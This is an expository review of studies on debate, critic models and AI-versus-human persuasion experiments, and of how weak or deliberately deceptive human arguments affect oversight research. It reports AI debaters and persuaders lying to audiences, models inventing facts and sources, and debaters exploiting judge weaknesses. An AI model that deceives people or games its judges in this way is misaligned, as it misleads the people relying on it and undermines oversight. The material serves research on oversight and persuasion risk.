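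Elasky and colleagues likewise found that the critic's opening statement provided almost all of the benefit and that later rebuttals added no measurable benefit. The weakened judge in the mathematics experiment did benefit from a reply, perhaps because it could not check the critic's false claims. Current evidence does not show whether rebuttal matters little in general or whether these models are bad at it. A good rebuttal can matter a great deal, as in the human debate about Pashkov, where the reply supplied the decisive evidence.

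Khan and colleagues also used an AI judge to compare quotations with and without arguments, which the human debates had not done. The judge was more accurate when debaters could present only quotations from the story than when they could add arguments. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because dishonest debaters could lie more easily. Even a fluent model's arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest side. Parrish and colleagues' human judges had also done slightly better with quotations alone, so hurried writing may not have been the main reason the freelancers' arguments failed to help.

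The AI experiments can't show how close the human advocates came to the best performance their task allowed. None of these later studies included human advocates, and the ones that varied skill used AI judges. Advocates succeed on the stories by finding the right passage, and on the mathematics and programming tasks by finding an error that the judge could have found unaided. A human debater who is good at one of these may be poor at the other, and success at either is weak evidence of how well a practised human liar would do against an equally practised opponent.

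## Arguments written to order as training data

Some AI models that argue for a position, including the debater that Arnesen and colleagues trained, first learned to argue by imitating people who had defended assigned positions. Parrish and colleagues also intended the 2,944 arguments their freelancers wrote as training data for models that explain competing answers.

The effect of weak advocacy on a model depends on what the model is trained to do. A debater model learns to write as the advocates wrote, including their mistakes. A critic model learns to point out errors in answers, so it needs flawed answers to train on, but artificial flaws may be poor practice. A judge model learns to predict which side is right, or which side people believed, and may do so by recognising careless writing.

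### IBM's crowd-written arguments

IBM's collection is much larger than the freelancers'. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) presents 30,497 arguments on 71 controversial topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. For each topic, the 280 contributors, mostly crowdworkers, wrote one argument in favour and one against, each 35 to 210 characters long. They earned extra for arguments that others rated highly.

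Ten people rated each argument. Setting aside their own opinion, they answered yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use the argument exactly as written in a speech supporting the same side. The researchers included hidden test questions to check that raters understood which side an argument supported, and removed anyone who got more than a fifth of these wrong.

They then turned the ten answers into a score from 0 to 1, giving more weight to raters who tended to agree with others. High scores were the most common, and lower scores were steadily rarer. One argument that scored 1 said that payday lenders' interest rates "are too high and trap people in debt". A misspelt sentence in favour of student loans that gave almost no reason scored 0.05. A second scoring method, which assumes that each argument is simply good or bad, put most arguments near 0 or 1. When Gretz and colleagues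 paired arguments for the same side of a topic, the two scores differed by more than 0.75 in 19.5 per cent of pairs under the second method, and in fewer than 1 per cent under the first. The apparent differences in quality between contributors therefore depend heavily on the scoring method.

The raters also disagreed a great deal about quality. Their agreement averaged 0.12 on quality and 0.83 on which side an argument supported, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Scores from two random halves of the raters had a correlation of only 0.42, which implies a reliability of about 0.6 for all ten together. Still, people who compared two arguments directly always preferred the higher-scoring one when the scores were more than 0.75 apart, and did so 66 per cent of the time when the gap was 0.25 or less.

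A high score means that an argument is usable, which is a much lower standard than being the best available. The topics have no agreed correct answers, so a model can learn from this collection to write or rank arguments, but not to tell true claims from false ones.

### Project Debater

IBM also compared some of these arguments with speeches by experts. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes Project Debater, which searched some 400 million newspaper articles for claims and evidence, added general arguments that people had written in advance, and arranged the material into speeches. Crowdworkers read opening speeches on 78 topics without knowing the source of each speech. Fifteen people rated each speech from 1 to 5 by how much they agreed that it was a good opening speech.

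For 23 of the topics, one of the speeches was a string of arguments from the IBM collection. Project Debater scored significantly higher than these speeches and significantly lower than expert human debaters, though it came fairly close to the experts. The speeches made from crowdworkers' arguments were therefore worse than the experts' speeches, partly because an expert plans a speech as a whole and nobody had planned how these arguments would fit together. For that reason, the result is weak evidence of the quality of each argument.

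In a second test, people read Project Debater's opening speech, an expert's speech for the other side, and Project Debater's reply. On 50 of the 78 topics, they gave it an average of at least 4 out of 5 for a "decent performance". Slonim and colleagues did not have them rate an experienced human debater in the same role, so this test can't show how far the system was behind one.

Votes at live debates are harder still to interpret. At Project Debater's public debut in 2019, 79 per cent of the audience already agreed with its position that governments should subsidise preschool. It could therefore win over at most 21 per cent of the audience, while its human opponent could win over 87 per cent. A debater can also inform an audience better than an opponent and still persuade fewer people. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim said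 that audiences at almost all of the live debates thought the system had added more to their knowledge than the human debater had.

### Paying people to make mistakes

OpenAI has paid people to produce flawed work for critic models to criticise. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), contractors summarised one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. For some of these tasks, the same contractor also wrote a misleading summary, which had to be clearly wrong but in a way that readers would take a long time to notice. It might contradict something the text only implied, or leave out an important detail that was easy to miss. The contractor then recorded the intended flaw.

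Other contractors looked for flaws in the summaries, with no time limit. They found the intended flaw 27 per cent of the time, or 45 per cent when they could also see a critic model's suggestions. Hourly workers can evidently hide a serious error from most readers, at least when the readers don't have to study the whole text. This is better evidence of skilled deception than the quality ratings that Parrish and colleagues gave their own writers. But it doesn't show that the readers believed the summaries, because they might have objected to something else.

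McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used the same idea to train CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it during a review. They also ran an existing critic model three times to check that it missed the bug at least once. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both critic models and the research team. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the team used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

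McAleese and colleagues compared the inserted bugs with errors that contractors had already noticed in ChatGPT's ordinary answers. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder to catch, and the team describes them as "quite different" from a model's natural errors. Some of that difference arises because the comparison leaves out natural errors that nobody had noticed.

Contractors had evidently missed many flaws in ChatGPT's training answers. The team ran CriticGPT on answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer with its critique agreed 24 per cent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique gave substantially lower ratings to only 6 per cent of them.

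CriticGPT was trained on bugs that contractors had inserted into code, and it learned to overlook the kinds of error they rarely inserted. Contractors still preferred its critiques of natural errors in code to human ones 63 per cent of the time. In automated tests, critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural errors. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because contractors rate critiques more consistently when they know of a specific bug that a good critique should mention.

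The benefit did not extend to the hardest natural errors tested. An early critic did not significantly help contractors choose between a working and a failing solution to a difficult programming problem.

McAleese and colleagues suggested training models to insert the bugs instead, hoping the errors would look more like a model's own. That may be difficult, because Kenton and colleagues' model made mistakes clumsily when told to make them. In the main experiments of Kenton and colleagues, and in those of Elasky and colleagues, critics worked on errors that models had made without being told to.

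### The limits of imitation

A model trained only to imitate its writers tends to argue about as well as they do. If the writers overlook the decisive passage in four stories out of ten, a perfect imitator will overlook it about as often. Saunders and colleagues accept that, because they trained their own critic only on examples, it was unlikely to produce a critique that none of their contractors would have written.

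They explain the limit with an analogy from complexity theory. People can demonstrate only solutions they can find, but they can often recognise good ones they could not have found. Training a model on people's judgments of its work can therefore make it more capable than training it on their examples.

The two OpenAI critics fit this account. People found critiques by Saunders and colleagues' model, which learned by imitation, helpful much less often than critiques written by humans. CriticGPT, which learned from ratings, caught many more inserted bugs than contractors from the pool that had trained it. But CriticGPT was also built on a much more capable model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. Even ordinary ChatGPT caught more of the bugs than the contractors did.

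The contractors' performance also shows how hard it is to tell limited effort from limited skill. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues nevertheless attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews, and then to unfamiliarity with some software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They add that some people could surely outperform the models.

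A model trained to imitate people's arguments can be useful even if it argues no better than they do. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, contractors found about 50 per cent more flaws when they could see up to eight of a model's critiques, even though each critique was typically less helpful than one written by a person. A model can write many drafts quickly, and a person or a second model can pick the best.

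The main danger for oversight research is that a model trained only on clumsy lies will also lie clumsily, making its judges seem better at detecting lies than they are.

### Learning to spot careless writing

Judge models can go wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose a careless phrase appears in 30 per cent of the arguments for wrong answers and, independently, in 10 per cent of the arguments for right ones. A judge model sees one argument for each answer and has learned only to mark down arguments that contain the phrase.

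In 27 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.9), only the wrong side uses the phrase, and the judge chooses correctly. In 7 per cent (0.1 × 0.7), only the right side uses it, and the judge chooses wrongly. In the other 66 per cent, both sides use it or neither does, so the judge guesses and is right half the time. Its accuracy is 27 + 33 = 60 per cent. In general, if the phrase appears in a share *w* of wrong-side arguments and *r* of right-side ones, accuracy is

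½ + ½(*w* − *r*).

Once both sides stop using the phrase, the judge's accuracy falls to 50 per cent. If only the dishonest side learns to avoid it, accuracy falls to 45 per cent, which is worse than chance.

Several weak clues can combine to give a judge a high score. A judge that found five independent phrases of this kind and sided against whichever argument contained more of them would be right about 78 per cent of the time. Testing the judge on new arguments by the same writers would not reveal that it relies on these phrases, because the new arguments would contain them too.

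Saunders and colleagues similarly suspected that their model trained to detect flawed summaries might recognise a contractor's style and associate it with more flaws. They also tested how well their models could tell an honest summary from a misleading one when given both. A model that scored each summary for flaws did better than a method based on the best written critique. It may have detected real flaws that the critic could not describe, or picked up on how people write when they are trying to mislead.

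McAleese and colleagues tested whether contractors who inserted bugs into code had left other clues that it had been altered. They trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models did poorly, so the contractors had probably left no obvious clues. Larger models did better, but the test can't show whether they detected subtler clues or the bugs themselves.

### Self-play, filtering and matched effort

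Self-play is the best-supported way to get past the limits of imitation. After training against copies of itself, Arnesen and colleagues' debater won 82.5 per cent of its debates against the version trained only to imitate people and GPT-4. The self-play training required no further human arguments, and the researchers did not have to tell the model which answers were correct.

Arnesen and colleagues never trained their judge on speeches by the new debaters, yet it became more accurate as those debaters improved. This is some evidence that the judge didn't rely mainly on signs of careless writing, because it would then probably have become less accurate as those signs disappeared. But self-play, like any training against a judge, can also teach debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

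Filtering removes the worst material before training. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (2023) reuses IBM arguments only if at least half of the raters considered them high quality. Because the raters agreed so little, this rule will discard some good arguments and keep some poor ones. It may be better at removing careless writing. According to *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), which introduced IBM's rating method, people who imagine using an argument in a speech should have little tolerance for obvious mistakes such as typos.

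Filtering out a known clue can remove much of the data. In the example above, dropping every pair in which either side uses the careless phrase would discard 37 per cent of the pairs and leave in any clue the researchers had not noticed. The check on inserted bugs is a more demanding filter, because contractors had to find an error that an existing critic could miss. McAleese and colleagues report that this check made the bugs subtler, but they do not report how much that contributed to CriticGPT's performance.

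Researchers can also try to match the effort behind the two sides, most simply by having the same people write for both. IBM did this with each topic, and Saunders and colleagues did it with their pairs of honest and misleading summaries. Parrish and colleagues gave each writer roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers to defend. A judge model then can't do well just by recognising who wrote an argument.

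The same person may still try harder on one side. Saunders and colleagues required contractors to make misleading summaries hard to see through, but did not require this of honest ones, and Parrish and colleagues paid freelancers larger bonuses for defending wrong answers. Matching effort is also harder now that paid writers can submit AI-generated text, perhaps for one side more than the other. None of these teams compared judge models trained on matched and unmatched arguments, so the case for matching effort rests on reasoning like the example above. Researchers could test it directly by training one judge on each kind of collection, then evaluating both on arguments by more skilled advocates.

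## Persuasion experiments that compare AI with people

Weak human arguments can cause more problems as the baseline in a persuasion experiment than as training data. Developers can train a model to argue better than the examples it first imitated, but no later step in the experiment corrects for people who argued badly.

The people in these experiments range from online participants paid £2.50 for 15 minutes to world champion debaters competing for a £1,000 prize. Most of the experiments are about policy questions, which have no agreed correct answer, so researchers measure how much the audience's views change.

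### Online participants with little at stake

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held ten-minute written debates. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side of a random topic, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and in some debates the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

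An earlier version, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reports that participants earned £2.50 for about 16 minutes. They received no bonus for persuading anyone and could take part only once, so they had no chance to improve.

When GPT-4 had the personal information, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when they debated another person. This means that when one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 64 per cent of the time (1.81/2.81). Without the information, the odds were 22 per cent higher than with a human opponent, or 55 per cent of such cases, and the difference was not significant. In *Author Correction* (2026), the team withdrew its claim that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it (p = 0.07).

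GPT-4 therefore had no clear general lead over people who prepared little and had no financial stake in the result. But Salvi and colleagues had told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the people wrote more than it did. The audience was also unusual, because the participants whose opinions the team measured were themselves arguing the other side. In every condition except the one with the informed GPT-4, they tended to move towards the side they had been told to defend, so the results reflect both how well their opponents argued and how far they convinced themselves.

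*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) gave its human writers slightly more reason to try. For each of 56 claims, such as that the law should regulate emotional AI companions, three participants each wrote a supporting argument of about 250 words. They knew that other people would rate their arguments and that only the most persuasive author would earn a bonus. Such a bonus may do little to motivate writers who doubt they can win it.

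In Anthropic's study, readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. The human arguments increased support the most, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, was not statistically significant. The model's score was an average over four prompts, so its best prompt would have scored higher. The most effective prompt overall let the models invent facts and sources, which the human writers were not specifically encouraged to do. Anthropic acknowledges that the writers were not experts in persuasion and that experts might have beaten both them and the models.

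### Paying people to persuade

Liu and Salvi's team worried that unmotivated participants had made AI look better than it was. So for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), they paid the human persuaders performance bonuses and paid the audience for correct answers.

The audience was 888 people taking a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to steer the quiz taker towards the correct or incorrect answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might not be helpful.

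| Answer the persuader had to defend | Quiz takers who followed Claude | Quiz takers who followed a person | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| Incorrect | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 points |

Claude's lead over people was about three times as large for incorrect answers as for correct ones, but this exaggerates the difference between deception and honest persuasion. People already persuaded 85 per cent of quiz takers of the correct answers, which left Claude little room to do better. Claude's odds of persuading a quiz taker were about 1.4 times those of people for correct answers and 1.5 times for incorrect ones.

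The experiment was effectively a consultancy, since each quiz taker heard one advocate, who defended the correct answer about half of the time. With the table's figures, the earlier formula for judge accuracy gives roughly 71 per cent with Claude and 75 per cent with people. As in Michael and colleagues' consultancies, the more persuasive advocate left its audience less accurate. People were better liars than GPT-4 in those consultancies, but here Claude was a better liar than people. The two experiments can't show how much of this reversal came from better AI, because the people differed as well as the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was newer than GPT-4, and it was compared with online participants who had no practice, whereas GPT-4 was compared with university students who had months of it.

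Liu and colleagues did not include a group of persuaders without bonuses, so it is also unclear whether the money made people more persuasive. The bonuses could not have given the persuaders skill or preparation. Claude's influence faded over the ten questions as quiz takers learned it was unreliable, but the human persuaders' influence did not fade.

### Why an overall average misleads

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the results of seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 usable comparisons, and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the AI's and the humans' average effects divided by the standard deviation. The overall figure was 0.02 in the AI's favour, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from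 −0.05 to 0.09.

This does not mean that AI and people are equally persuasive. About 76 per cent of the variation between the 12 results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Five of the results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already several years out of date. Seven of the 12 came from single messages and five from conversations. Some studies measured what people did in a quiz, and others measured only how effective a message seemed to people. The human material included online participants' arguments, real propaganda and messages from a public health authority.

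An average over such different baselines depends on which experiments researchers ran. Suppose an AI beats crowdworkers by 8 points and loses to professional campaigners by 8. With one study of each, its average lead is zero. A second study with crowdworkers would raise the average to 2.7 points, although neither the AI nor the people had changed.

Hölbling and colleagues tested whether the model, the format or the subject explained the differences. They did not test the skill, pay or preparation of the human persuaders. No single factor was significant. An analysis combining all three estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models. They warn that this analysis may fit the data too closely to be trusted. Their search ended in May 2025, before the experiments with the strongest human baselines.

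### Professional messages and experienced debaters

Some researchers have used professional work as the baseline. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports an experiment with 4,955 people in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of human experts, and more persuasive on some issues. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found that they were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The Claude models did best and Grok did worst, so the size of AI's lead depends on which model is tested as well as which people it is compared with.

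Advertisements are a demanding baseline in that professionals have had time to polish them, but they can't answer objections. *This House Debates AI* (2026) describes a comparison with people who could. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, took part in 100 written debates against 20 experienced debaters, with five people rating each debate. The model won 51.2 per cent of the time and came sixth among the 21 debaters on average score. However, the raters judged who had won, and a debater can win without changing anyone's opinion of the subject.

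### Champion debaters, canvassers and selected crowdworkers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. It reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people had a total of 18,978 text conversations with a human or an AI.

Three of the experiments concerned attitudes. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group talked to ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. Participants were not told whether their partner was a person. The AI persuaders were six leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by supplying information, a strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

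Hackenburg and colleagues recruited four groups of people to compete with these models. The first group, the random laypeople, were online workers chosen to represent the British population. They were paid as in Liu and colleagues' experiment, with a small bonus for the best tenth.

The second group came from a three-week tournament in which 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations over four elimination rounds. The researchers invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They included four world champions and 11 continental champions, and had competed for an average of nearly nine years. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

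| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Prizes | Average bonus per conversation | Notice of the issues | Paid research | Practice | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | £10 for the top 10% | None | None | None | None | 8.2 points |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four | About £8 | 4 days | None | 3 hours | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four | None | 7 days | None | None | 5.9 points |
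| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | £250 to £1,000 for the top four | About £8.50 | 21 days | About 8 hours | 1.5 hours | 4.6 points |

The bonus per conversation was £15 multiplied by the persuader's effect relative to the AI's. An average debater who became 10% more persuasive would have earned another 85 pence per conversation, or about £16 over the roughly 18 conversations each debater held. This was a modest incentive to improve, though the prizes and professional pride may have mattered more.

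The debaters also voted on which policy positions everyone would argue for, so unlike the other groups, they could avoid positions they expected to find hard to defend. The AI still beat them on the same positions. It led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed with the position.

### How much of the lead depends on the baseline

All four leads in the table come from one statistical model, so they can be compared directly. If the researchers had tested AI only against random laypeople, they would have reported a lead of 8.2 points. Against elite debaters it was 4.6, which means that the choice of people accounts for

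(8.2 − 4.6) / 8.2 = 44 per cent

of the larger figure. The corresponding share is 32 per cent for the selected laypeople and 28 per cent for the canvassers.

These shares are imprecise because the 3.6-point difference between the two leads has a margin of error of roughly 2 points. The true share for elite debaters could be anywhere from about 20 to 70 per cent. Even so, AI's lead over champion debaters, the best people tested, is clearly smaller than its lead over ordinary online workers, though probably more than half as large.

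The absolute effects show the same pattern. Compared with the control group, random laypeople shifted attitudes by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, selected laypeople by 7.2 and elite debaters by 8.3. The AI shifted them by about 12.9 points, making it 2.7 times as persuasive as random laypeople and 1.6 times as persuasive as elite debaters.

The reasons some groups did better than others are much harder to work out. The selected laypeople had won their places through the tournament, and they also earned twice the hourly pay of the random laypeople, competed for larger prizes, knew the issues four days in advance and had held about 13 practice conversations. The debaters competed for the same prizes as the selected laypeople, but they had far more experience, higher hourly pay, longer notice, paid research time and less practice with the chat. No experiment varied the bonus while holding everything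 else constant, so the effect of pay alone is unknown. Hourly pay is a particularly poor guide to how persuasive a group was. The canvassers earned almost six times as much per hour as the selected laypeople and were, if anything, slightly less persuasive, but they had no practice with the chat and no bonus per conversation.

The selected laypeople were 2.5 points more persuasive than the random ones, and selection may not explain the whole difference. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuaders within each group varied very little in ability, with a pooled standard deviation estimated at 0.7 points. If random laypeople varied by that much, even a perfect tournament that picked the best tenth would raise the average by only about 1.2 points (1.755 × 0.7). Practice, pay and advance notice may account for the rest, although the margin of error is wide enough for selection to explain all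 2.5 points.

Such small differences also make it unlikely that many individuals could beat the AI, even though people did worse on average. Across the first two experiments, the researchers estimated each human persuader's effect, counting debaters twice if they returned after coaching. None of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's, and the highest, for a coached debater, was 4.0 points below it.

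That estimate pulls each person's result towards their group's average, which is sensible because each random layperson held only about eight conversations. A second calculation without this adjustment put three persuaders significantly above the AI, but about 16 would have scored that high by chance if everyone had been exactly as good as the AI. The experiment could still have missed a rare, exceptional persuader, especially one in a profession it didn't sample. Hackenburg and colleagues say experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better.

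### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

For the second experiment, 43 of the elite debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, again with pay and bonuses. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and reread their own conversations. They could also see how much each conversation had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have written at any point.

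The debaters began to write more like the AI in some ways. Their messages became 19 per cent longer and contained 54 per cent more checkable factual claims. But the debaters became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

To measure how coaching affected the AI's lead over elite debaters, the researchers used a model that estimated the AI's performance separately in each experiment. The estimated lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points afterwards. In the pooled analysis, the lead before coaching was only 4.6 points, so subtracting 4.1 from that figure would understate how much the gap narrowed. Only about half of the 1.9-point narrowing seems to come from the debaters' improvement, because the AI apparently also did slightly worse in the second experiment.

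Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages had a much larger effect. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second, Hackenburg and colleagues included a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55 words. The estimated difference in persuasiveness between this version and the coached debaters was zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the restricted one.

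The team thinks the AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation when unrestricted and 12 when restricted. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. Restricting the AI lowered the audience's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, and their ratings of how well it understood them by about 7.

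This explanation also fits Salvi and colleagues' result reasonably well. In their experiment, GPT-4 could write only a sentence or two at a time, and without personal information it did not clearly beat people. The explanation fits less well with Liu and colleagues' suggestion that AI persuades by expressing more conviction. In Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, the AI used fewer emphatic words than people did, and controlling for such language did not reduce its lead.

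The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, however. Judging by the reported increase, the coached debaters made only four or five checkable claims per conversation, yet they were as persuasive as a restricted AI that made about 12. The researchers can't say whether each additional claim persuades a little, whether more claims make it likelier that one will matter to the listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

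The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied. Unlike a debate judge, they heard from no opponent who could point out such claims.

### Did the format handicap people?

If AI's lead comes from writing quickly, rules that slow people down matter a lot. The chat allowed only text, nobody could paste into it, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A debater who had spent eight hours researching the issues had to retype every prepared statistic.

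Fifty-four words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute, and that time also included reading the other person's message. Many people don't type much faster than this, so the debaters may have had little time left to think. Someone speaking at an ordinary 150 words a minute would have said almost 240 words in the same time, not far short of the AI's 294.

Hackenburg and colleagues respond to each complaint. They blocked pasting to stop participants from passing off AI-generated text as their own, and they concede that this may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can use prepared answers. They also checked two other possible disadvantages for the human persuaders. Audience members waited longer to be matched with a person than with an AI, but the wait did not change the AI's lead, and human persuaders did not become less effective as they held more conversations.

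They accept that people might be more or less persuasive by voice, on video or face to face. They cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and another experiment in which attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. This is a good reply to the idea that a human face or voice would make up the difference. It is weaker on the point about speed, because showing someone the same message on video doesn't test whether a persuader who can talk will say more.

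A spoken contest would also limit how much the AI could say, since people can only listen so fast. Both sides would then produce words at a similar rate, much as the coached debaters and the restricted AI did when they tied. The AI might still fit more facts into each minute.

*Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, an essay by someone with about eight years' experience of competitive debate, argues that AI beats people when both sides get the same amount of time, but draws when both must write at the same speed and length. Giving both sides equal time is the better guide to what happens when a campaign replaces its online chat staff with chatbots, because the chatbots would keep their speed, while matching speed and length is better for judging whether AI chooses better arguments. Neither comparison shows how campaign workers would do if they could paste in prepared answers,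 which is how many organisations already answer messages. Prepared answers would probably reduce AI's lead, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Donations, and what remained months later

The fourth experiment gave the canvassers a more familiar task. Eighteen canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, asked people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what donations achieve in practice.

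Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give, and its donors gave more on average. The AI's advantage of 14.7 pence has a margin of error of 3.4 pence, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio of about three to one is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

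The task still differed considerably from the canvassers' ordinary work. They normally talk to donors in person, and they had raised an average of about £36 per donor for the same charity, all of it the donors' own money. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The money makes the result more informative than a survey answer, but the result doesn't establish that AI would outperform these canvassers at their job.

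In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants from all four experiments to answer the questions again. The 2,782 who answered again about the policy issues did so five to ten months after their conversations. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 but was still statistically significant. People who had talked about donations received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

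The researchers did not preregister this follow-up. But a difference that lasts for months is hard to explain by participants saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear, a common worry about experiments that ask for the same opinion twice within 15 minutes.

Linch accepts that AI beats professionals in these conversations, but places its persuasive ability in the wider world somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional. Linch's main reason is that AI has had less visible influence than a professional-level persuader should have. Visible influence is a broader standard, since it includes building relationships, attracting attention and influencing large groups. It also depends on how often AI gets the chance to persuade anyone. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were paid to spend 14 minutes talking with a stranger, but outside an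 experiment a persuader must first get someone to stay and listen. The experiments did not test this skill, which canvassers have practiced for years.

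## Laboratory experiments on belief, pay and effort

The persuasion experiments do not show how much a bonus improves advocacy, or whether people argue worse when they have to defend a view they reject. Psychologists and economists have studied both questions for decades, mostly with shorter and simpler tasks.

### Arguing for a view you reject

When people list arguments on a controversial issue, they usually think of more for their own side than for the other, a tendency psychologists call *myside bias*. David Perkins and colleagues, who first described it in the 1980s, found that people with higher intelligence test scores gave more arguments for their own side but hardly any more for the other. In *Associations between myside bias on an informal reasoning task*, Toplak and Stanovich (2003) found the same imbalance in 112 undergraduates, though it was smaller among those with more years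 of education.

These experiments measured how many arguments people could list for each side. Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, instead tested how well people could defend an assigned side. They asked 86 students at Miami University in Ohio about a proposal to make every student take two years of mathematics, including calculus. All but two opposed it. The students could read eight short arguments for the proposal and eight against, and take notes. They then wrote an essay for the side the researchers assigned them.

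Essays against the proposal, which nearly all the writers agreed with, scored 42.2 on average, and essays in favour scored 40.7. The difference is a little under half a standard deviation. If you picked one essay from each group at random, the one against the proposal would have the higher score about 63 per cent of the time.

The essays in favour were also shorter. Wolfe and Britt report that they averaged 288 words, compared with 549 for the essays against, but 288 looks like a misprint because the average for all 86 essays was 470. An average of about 387 would fit, and would make the essays for the unpopular side roughly 30 per cent shorter.

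The experiment is only modest evidence that disbelief weakens advocacy. The scores depended on how many claims and reasons an essay contained and how fully it explained them, and nobody tested whether the essays convinced a reader. Compulsory calculus may also be hard to defend, and because almost every student disliked the proposal, the experiment can't separate the effect of disbelief from the effect of a weak case.

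Forty per cent of the students' essays never mentioned an argument against the writer's position. Disbelief in that position doesn't seem to explain the omission, because it was about as common when students defended the popular side (36 per cent) as when they defended the unpopular one (43 per cent). Wolfe and Britt attribute it to mistaken ideas about what makes a good argument, such as the belief that the side with the most facts wins. By contrast, the great majority of the 35 published opinion pieces they examined in an earlier study dealt with the other side, usually to rebut it.

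Wolfe and Britt also told half of the students to read enough to gain a balanced understanding of the issue. Of these students, 27.5 per cent wrote one-sided essays, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The difference came entirely from students defending the popular side, among whom the share was 11 per cent with the instruction and 56 per cent without it. Among those defending the unpopular side, it was 43 per cent either way. Each of these groups had only about 20 students, so the exact figures are unreliable, but there is no sign that the instruction helped people argue for a view they rejected.

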